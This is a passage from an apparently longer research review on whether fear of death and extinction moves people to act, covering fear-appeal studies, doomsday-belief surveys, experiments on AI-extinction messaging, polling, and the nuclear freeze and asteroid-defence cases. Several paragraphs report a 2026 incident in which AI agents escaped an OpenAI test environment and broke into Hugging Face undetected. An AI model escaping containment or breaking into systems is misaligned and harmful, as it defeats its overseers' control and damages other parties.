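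This supports Witte's claim that efficacy matters, but not her account of what happens without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which frightening people made matters worse. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had been more pessimistic in an earlier meta-analysis (2013), which included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did. Frightening messages changed behaviour when efficacy was high, but had no reliable effect when it was low. In 2018 Kok and others renewed the criticism, arguing that many of the people health campaigns most need to reach have little confidence they can change.

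Both sides think fear works best with a remedy, but they disagree about whether fear alone does a little good or none. Neither meta-analysis shows that fear without a remedy regularly backfires.

Research on fear appeals deserves some of the suspicion directed at terror management theory, because small published studies may have exaggerated both effects. The average sample in the 2015 meta-analysis had about 110 people, nearly twice as many as a typical experiment on death reminders but still few. Nobody has tested the main findings on fear appeals as rigorously as Many Labs 4 tested terror management theory. The evidence for efficacy is still stronger than the evidence for terror management theory, because it doesn't depend on subtle reactions to an essay, and because the Yale study counted actual visits to a clinic.

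Many people at risk of Huntington's disease also turn away from a danger they can't do anything about. The disease is fatal and incurable, and each child of a carrier has a one in two chance of inheriting the gene. A reliable genetic test has existed since 1993, but only a minority of people at risk take it. Fear is one possible reason, but a result can also affect insurance, and someone may sensibly decide that bad news she can't use would spoil the good years she has left.

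### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Most fear appeals concern actions people can take to protect themselves. Climate change is more like extinction, because one person's efforts make almost no difference to their own safety. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team tested 11 short messages or exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message described the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style familiar from the news.

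The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a dull number-spotting task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of the task, and the researchers had a tree planted for each completed page.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other message did. None of the 11 messages increased the number of trees, and several, including the gloomy one, reduced it. Fear, or the sadness and anger that came with it, seems to have moved people to do a task that takes a few seconds but not one that takes several minutes.

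Fear may explain little of the fall in tree planting. Someone who has just read a long message has less patience for a tedious task, and some messages that weren't gloomy also reduced planting. Participants finished more than five pages of the task on average, which left limited room for improvement. Planting a tree is also a small response to global catastrophe, and someone who thinks it pointless may still be willing to vote for a carbon tax.

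The result makes it harder to explain AI's low ranking by fear alone. Naming AI as a top issue in a poll takes no more effort than sharing a post, so a frightened voter should be fairly willing to do it, unless two other issues matter more to her.

### People who expect the world to end

Some people think about catastrophe without any message prompting them. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people across six pilot studies in the United States and Canada and a main study of 1,409 Americans. About a third of those in the main study thought the world would end within their lifetime.

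Earlier research had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues measured five beliefs separately, then asked each participant about one group of risks: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risks were and how much of them they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), such action included spending 10% of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government. In the United States, 10% of GDP is roughly $3 trillion a year, about 75 times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

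The next table shows the main patterns described in Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), StudyFinds, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

| Belief about the end of the world | Attitudes that went with it |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing risks as more severe; more support for extreme action |
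| A god or supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| One has some personal control over it | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |
| It will turn out to be a good thing | More tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

People who expect the end soon took the risks more seriously and were more interested in preventing them, the opposite of what one would expect if the thought of the end made people turn away. Support for action was also lower among people who leave the outcome to God and higher among people who think they have some control, as one would expect if efficacy matters. The last row of the table is puzzling because people who look forward to the apocalypse have little obvious reason to support martial law to prevent it. The researchers could not explain this result, even after allowing for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial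 thinking.

All of these findings are correlational. Someone may support drastic measures because they think the end is near, or they may have come to think so because they already worried about nuclear war. Something else, such as a general distrust of institutions, might cause both. StudyFinds reports that the five beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, compared with 3% for a death reminder. That comparison favors the beliefs, because saying that humans will soon end the world and saying that global risks are severe are partly the same opinion, so the two answers are bound to correlate.

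The survey did not measure fear directly either, and a person can expect the world to end without being afraid. StudyFinds notes that the new scale is distinct from measures of anxiety about death. The survey also recorded what people said they would support, not what they did.

People also mean different things by "the end of the world". Matthew Billet, the lead researcher, told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the physical destruction of the Earth. Only 3.1% of participants in the study that Coleman and colleagues cite expected human extinction within a century, so many of Billet's respondents must have had something else in mind, presumably the return of Christ for some of them.

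Some people who tell pollsters that the world will end soon, but never act on it, may be expressing a mood more than a belief about what will happen. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near, and 8% named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they would never need to repay, so the post infers that they didn't really believe it. The post offers no data on their borrowing, but the inference is reasonable.

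A third explanation for doing nothing, besides avoidance and a lack of efficacy, is that people only half believe the world is about to end. A person who half believes it has no terror to suppress, and giving her a plan would not make her act on it.

### From one's own death to everyone's

The evidence suggests that fear prompts action when people think the action will work. The map in the Yale experiment and the differences between messages with and without a remedy support this, and Billet's survey supports it more weakly. People also turn away from threats, as Huntington's disease suggests, but the broad claim that reminders of death drive people back to their nation and religion has failed its largest direct tests. Becker could still be right that culture helps people live with mortality, since a half-hour experiment can hardly refute a theory about why religions exist, but the experiments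 that once seemed to confirm his theory no longer give much reason to believe it.

It is much less certain how far any of this applies to extinction. People already know that they will die, but they may not believe a warning about AI, and disbelief is easy to mistake for denial. Extinction would also take away the comforts that terror management theory relies on, since no nation would be left to remember anyone. The theory might therefore predict either that people will cling to their culture more tightly or that they will find no comfort in it, so it is hard to see what result would count against it.

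Fear-appeal experiments on injections and toothbrushes don't show whether fear leads people to act when they can't remove the danger themselves. A woman who fears tetanus can get an injection this afternoon and be safe. If she fears extinction, she can only vote, donate or join other people who are trying to change what governments and companies do. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought governments could do far more about the risk than ordinary citizens could, so they believe in a remedy they don't control.

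Pollsters could also ask voters who expect extinction from AI but rank the issue low whether they avoid news about it and whether they think any government could reduce the danger. If Lifton is right, many of these voters will avoid the news even though they think a government could help. If Witte is right, most of those who avoid the news will think that no government could.

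## Does warning of extinction win support for AI policy?

Campaigners who want governments to control AI need voters to demand it, but they disagree about whether to tell voters that AI might kill them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers have tested such messages, but few have shown whether the messages won support for a policy.

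### Plain warnings or everyday harms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, favour stating the danger plainly. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and it calls for an international halt. On this view, nearly everyone already wants to live, so campaigners only need to convince people that the danger is real, without changing their values. A milder message may also win support for the wrong policy. Someone who fears for her job may want retraining or a tax on AI companies, but neither would stop a company from building a lethal AI.

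Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that extinction is a real danger but think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, and underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of sudden, rapid AI progress seem unrealistic to them. As evidence, they cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which changed little in response to the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. In August 2025, news of the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot set off a surge in searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose too.

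They still hope to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anger about chatbots that harm children could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and these rules might also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into one environmental agenda. They admit the effort could stall at age limits for chatbots. It could also produce good rules for products on sale but leave out the systems a company runs inside its own laboratory, where the most capable ones appear first.

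### Eighteen messages compared

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their view on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

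Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method shows which messages people prefer to the others, but not whether any of them works. In each question, people choose one message as most compelling and one as least compelling. If a message's score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, the 18 scores must add up to zero, so some messages will score badly even if all of them would move people to act. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 20% after reading about jobs, and 19% after reading about extinction. Extinction could still rank last, although it nearly doubled the number of signatures. The ranking could also be the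 same if none of the messages increased signatures.

Respondents did not sign anything or say whether they believed the messages. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead to little political action.

The test also does not show why messages about extinction did badly. Respondents may have wanted to avoid thinking about death, but they may equally have thought extinction unlikely or doubted that a petition could prevent it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though these weapons threaten death on a huge scale. When focus-group participants talked about children, they kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. These results give little reason to think that people turn away from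 any mention of death, though other people's deaths may be easier to think about than one's own. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of terror management theory "inferential", and the theory's findings have replicated poorly.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, about the middle of the range. The extinction theme might also have scored higher with better-written messages.

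The paper's four authors work for organisations with an interest in how people campaign on AI. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another for Blue State, a campaign agency. The fourth works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. Since the authors think extinction is a real danger, they had no obvious motive to make the theme look weak, but they were testing a strategy they had already argued for.

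### What extinction stories change

To learn whether a warning changes people's minds, researchers must compare people who read it with people who did not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential risk, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none.

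The next table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading none. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
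| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

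A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by a point. That is a modest effect, but people read only five headlines. The experiments were designed mainly to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The only result suggesting that it does was the fall of 0.42 in how much people thought present harms would matter, and the larger experiment in June did not replicate it.

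These results measure what individuals believe, and a person can worry about two things at once. Governments are more constrained, because a parliament that spends a month on one AI bill can't spend that month on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

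Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI policies and about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their paper reports only the ratings of risks and benefits. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, did report results on policy. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles, or none. Each article said that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

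The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The differences between the three could have been due to chance, but average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. They also found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work, which matches the research on fear appeals and efficacy. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems.

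It makes sense that the best message depends on the policy. Voters can support an AI agency without being alarmed, since governments already have agencies for many things, but they are unlikely to want companies to stop developing advanced AI unless they think something terrible may happen. Campaigners who want such a halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, may therefore have to frighten people, while those who want audits may not.

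The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and urged caution about the results. *Paper Summary*, an account of a study in the United States and the Netherlands, reports that news items can raise awareness of extinction from AI, and that people with heightened awareness widely endorsed government regulation. These people may have favoured regulation anyway.

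None of these studies shows whether a warning about extinction wins more support for a given policy than a warning about jobs does. The registered trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* may help answer this. Its planned sample is 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. With groups of that size, the trial would usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation but would often miss a smaller one.

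### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examined how an hour of argument affected people's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

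Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the event's effect because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

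Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher probability afterwards and none a lower one, for an average rise of 12 points. Among people who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have given more weight to the counterarguments, but two people's answers are very weak evidence of that.

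People who attend an evening talk on this book are not typical voters. Before Soares began, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and without a follow-up it can't show whether the change lasted. Respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who also co-wrote the study. They also did not say which policies they supported. The event shows that a calm discussion can persuade some interested newcomers, but most voters will never attend one.

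### Why people reject the warning

Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans in 2023 whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. Each person could give more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
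| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The 36% who cited other priorities were only about 11% of everyone asked. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% vs. 28%), and many of those who gave it mentioned climate change. A campaigner could drop the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to win over people who objected mainly to that, but would lose a quick way to convey how large the danger is.

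Most of the other reasons are factual beliefs, which events can change. One respondent had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that it still hadn't 39 years later. Another could not get Siri to take down a text message. Both were sensible arguments in 2023, but the second is much weaker now. Many people also seemed to think that if AI wasn't dangerous yet, nobody needed to act yet, which does not follow if precautions take years to prepare.

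Nobody in the table says the subject is too upsetting to think about. Fear may still have played a part, since Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons can be rationalisations. The sample also came from an online panel, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population. Still, these answers read much more like ordinary disbelief than terror.

### Making the danger believable

If disbelief is the main obstacle, campaigners need evidence more than eloquence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes an attempt to find such evidence. Engagious ran separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026, and again in August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting.

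In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run three of the leading AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. This is perhaps unsurprising, since listeners have some reason to doubt the sincerity of executives who say their product could kill everyone but keep building it.

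For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's system had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophe, which had sounded like conjecture in July, now seemed plausible to them. The script began with present harms such as job losses and harm to children, then covered the break-in, future catastrophe and, finally, specific regulations. It therefore combined the present harms that Trippenbach and colleagues would start with and the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares want people to hear about.

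These were small qualitative groups, and the firm that wrote the scripts also judged how well they worked. The August script differed in other ways. For example, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. Engagious can't separate the effect of the break-in from these changes or from chance differences between the groups.

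In July, its participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and compulsory reporting of dangerous incidents. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If people back such rules without fearing extinction, warnings can add little to that support. Warnings might still persuade people to make AI a higher priority or accept measures that require sacrifices from them.

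Larger surveys also find that the public already supports regulation. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. The researchers also asked each respondent about a hypothetical candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Candidates who favoured this liability gained support from both Trump and Harris voters, though Toscano and Stone advise readers to be somewhat sceptical of what people say about switching votes.

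The survey did not test a message about extinction, but respondents did say when companies should face major fines. Of those respondents, 70% supported fines if a company's AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. People apparently think the law should take a machine beyond human control seriously, at least when they can picture the damage.

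Messages about jobs can also sway voters, though not necessarily towards AI safety. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires for profiting from AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The paper's example promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing to anyone whose work AI takes over. A government could keep those promises without reducing the risk of extinction.

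### Whether it is fair to frighten people

Messages about everyday harms are not always honest. The same example opens by claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that this figure has no credible empirical basis and that mainstream economic estimates are far lower. ITIF is a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, but a campaign that uses such a number should still be able to cite its source.

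Critics more often direct the charge of fearmongering at people who warn of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* examines an editorial in which *Nature* complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The word "fearmongering" suggests that someone is exaggerating a danger to alarm people. A person who sincerely thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and gives her reasons, is not doing that, even if she turns out to be wrong.

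A sincere speaker should also tell her audience how uncertain the risk is and how many informed people disagree. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. After the talk at Harvard, the audience's median was 70%. The questions differed, AI had advanced a lot in between, and the researchers may have been wrong. Still, anyone who leaves a talk with an estimate 14 times as high as the typical researcher's should at least know about the gap. Kestin's counterarguments made that event fairer than a poster or a thirty-second advertisement could be.

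*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls MIRI's account of AI deterministic, and makes the same criticism of a techno-optimist manifesto and of critics who focus on present harms. It argues that stories like these narrow the choices that seem open to a democracy. The criticism seems only partly right about Yudkowsky and Soares. They state very confidently in their book's title what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, but they leave open whether anyone will, and they wrote the book to influence that decision.

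Overconfidence matters more when the subject is the audience's own deaths. A woman of 30 who comes to believe that she will probably die within ten years may stop saving for a pension or decide against having a child. She had good reason to want the warning if it was right, but if it was wrong, she gave these things up because someone else was too certain. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 5% does not need to imply that it is 90%, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is alarming enough.

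Even an accurate warning can cause distress, and a public campaign can't ask people beforehand whether they want to hear it. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to be tested, but a test could not save them. A warning about extinction might help prevent it, because governments may be able to act and may need voters' support to do so. None of the experiments on AI messages followed participants long enough to show whether any distress lasted.

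Saying nothing about extinction can mislead people too. A doctor who suspects cancer might talk only about the patient's cough because she has noticed that patients stop listening when they hear the word "cancer". Everything she says may be true, and the patient may agree to the right scan, but he doesn't know the real reason for it and may cancel if the cough clears up. Similarly, voters who supported a rule on chatbots to protect their children might lose interest once chatbots became safer for children, however dangerous other AI systems had become.

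The comparison is unfair to campaigners who really care about jobs and children too, and who say what else they fear when asked. Campaigners don't have to give all their reasons in every advertisement. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their reasons, so anyone who looks can learn that they also hope to prevent a catastrophe. But most parents who see a message about chatbots won't look, and some of them might have wanted to know about that other aim.

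## When fear for survival has changed policy

A campaign can convince people that a danger is real without changing government policy. Experiments on messages measure only what people say, so evidence about governments has to come from history. In the early 1980s, Americans feared nuclear war, and millions voted for a plan to make it less likely. Few people protest about asteroids, but NASA has spent more than a billion dollars on finding and deflecting them. A large share of the public worries about AI, and the incidents of 2026 might have turned that worry into political pressure.

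### The nuclear freeze

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and began a large military build-up, while members of his administration talked about surviving a nuclear war. One Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, told a journalist that people could dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile dirt on top.

In 1980, the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. People could follow the proposal without understanding missile ranges, and a town meeting could debate it and vote in one evening.

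Campaigners first put a nuclear weapons freeze to voters in November 1980, in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. All three approved it, although many of the same towns voted for Reagan that day. In June 1982, about a million people demonstrated for disarmament in and around New York's Central Park. That autumn, ten states voted on the freeze. All but Arizona approved it, and it won about 60% of the votes overall. No marcher or voter could expect to become measurably safer by taking part, so the collective-action problem does not always stop people from acting.

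In national polls, around 70% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze. But support fell steeply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or gain an advantage. Many people seem to have liked the idea of a mutual freeze without having decided how much risk they would accept to achieve it.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. It passed a non-binding version in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but approved funding for the MX missile later the same month. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan.

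Low priority among voters cannot fully explain that defeat. In Gallup's polls between late 1983 and 1985, war and international tension often ranked at or near the top of the country's most important problems. Voters could fear nuclear war and still trust Reagan to prevent it, since he also said he wanted fewer nuclear weapons.

The antinuclear movement may have had more influence on Reagan's arms control proposals. In November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, he proposed that both sides give up their medium-range missiles there. He announced talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, as the freeze campaign was spreading across the country. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has argued that public pressure helped bring the administration to these talks. The timing supports his argument, although critics at the time suspected that Reagan had chosen terms the Soviet Union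 would refuse.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million Americans watched it. Supporters of a nuclear freeze hoped the film would turn viewers against the arms race, and many conservatives feared it would.

Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) compared people's views before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. The film made viewers think more about nuclear war, but had much less effect on their opinions about defence and arms control. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak also studied viewers before and after. They found some changes in how people thought about nuclear war, including how grim survival would be, but far less upheaval than commentators had predicted. William Adams and his colleagues polled Americans shortly before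 and shortly after the film and found almost no change in opinion.

People chose whether to watch, so viewers may already have differed from everyone else. Opinion also had little room to move, because a large majority already supported a freeze and the country had been arguing about it for three years. Still, in all three studies the film affected attention more than opinion. The film aired 20 days after the Senate had rejected the freeze, too late for that attention to influence the vote.

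Reagan had seen the film in advance, at Camp David on 10 October. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. People often quote the first remark as evidence that the film turned him towards disarmament, but the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe the following month.

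Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before he saw the film, and in March 1983 he had proposed a missile defence that he hoped would make them obsolete. That autumn he attended a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and Washington later received intelligence that a NATO exercise in November had alarmed Soviet leaders. He took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in a speech in January 1984. The film may have contributed, but too much else happened in those months to isolate its effect.

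In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By then the freeze movement had been shrinking for several years. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons, and agreed in 1987 to a separate deal on these missiles even though Reagan would not give up missile defence. The change of leader in Moscow explains the treaty's timing better than the protests or Reagan's build-up, since both had been under way for years, though supporters of the build-up say it forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Public pressure better explains why the proposal to abolish these missiles had already been made.

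### Defending the Earth from asteroids

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Asteroids ranked seventh, with only 37% at least somewhat concerned about them, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons. Even so, when Pew asked Americans in 2023 what NASA should do, 60% called monitoring asteroids a top priority, the highest share for any task listed. Only 12% said the same of sending astronauts to the Moon. Respondents were comparing NASA's tasks with one another, so their answers don't show that they would put asteroids above health care.

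Scientists supplied most of the early pressure to search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. At Congress's request, NASA organised a study of how to search for dangerous objects, and the study reported in 1992. Two years later, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal slightly late.

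The next target had support from experts but little public pressure behind it. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. An asteroid that size could destroy a large city and the region around it. Congress did not provide enough money for a suitable space telescope, and by the deadline astronomers had found fewer than half of the asteroids. NASA now plans to launch the telescope in 2027 or 2028.

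In February 2013, an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. This vivid event may have helped increase NASA's budget for near-Earth objects, but the budget had already grown fivefold, from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012. It doubled to $40 million in 2014 and later reached about $150 million a year, or less than 50 cents per American.

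In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The impact shortened the asteroid's orbit, which had taken nearly 12 hours, by about 33 minutes. No mass movement had demanded the mission, which cost roughly $325 million.

Policy can therefore change without mass fear. But asteroids are an unusually easy case, because the precautions are cheap, one country can take them alone, and no company makes money from asteroid impacts. Even so, experts got a telescope many years late. Limits on nuclear weapons or AI take something away from powerful people, who will resist unless others put pressure on them. The asteroid case does not show that experts can control AI without public support.

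### Concern about AI since 2023

In the years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, concern about AI fell and then began to rise again. In April 2023, just after technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov polled 20,810 American adults and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It began to rise again after March 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

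Answers to questions about AI in general also show no steady growth. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether they think AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether they think the government does enough to regulate it. Each row of the table follows one question.

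| View of American adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, then 43% | 36% | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Government does not do enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | | | 69% | 74% |

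The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023, from 38% to 52%. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot show whether that incident alarmed people.

The best evidence of a recent rise in fear of extinction is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of Americans are liberals, their increase alone would add about five points to the national figure. With figures from only two dates, three years apart, we can't tell how much of the rise followed the July break-in. Liberals may also have grown warier of AI because Donald Trump and several technology executives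 became allies.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March in which majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, and the parties disagreed least about AI regulation. By September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend, but a party split over the danger would make it easier for a Republican government to ignore the danger.

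In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Comparing this figure with earlier polls does not show whether concern has risen or fallen, because the questions differed. In March, 80% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI, but that question did not mention survival. YouGov's 46% in 2023 was for concern that AI "will" end the human race, which is a stronger claim than that it "could" threaten survival.

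### From the break-in to the White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Nobody died, but the incident looked much more like the start of a science-fiction disaster than anything campaigners could have pointed to in 2023.

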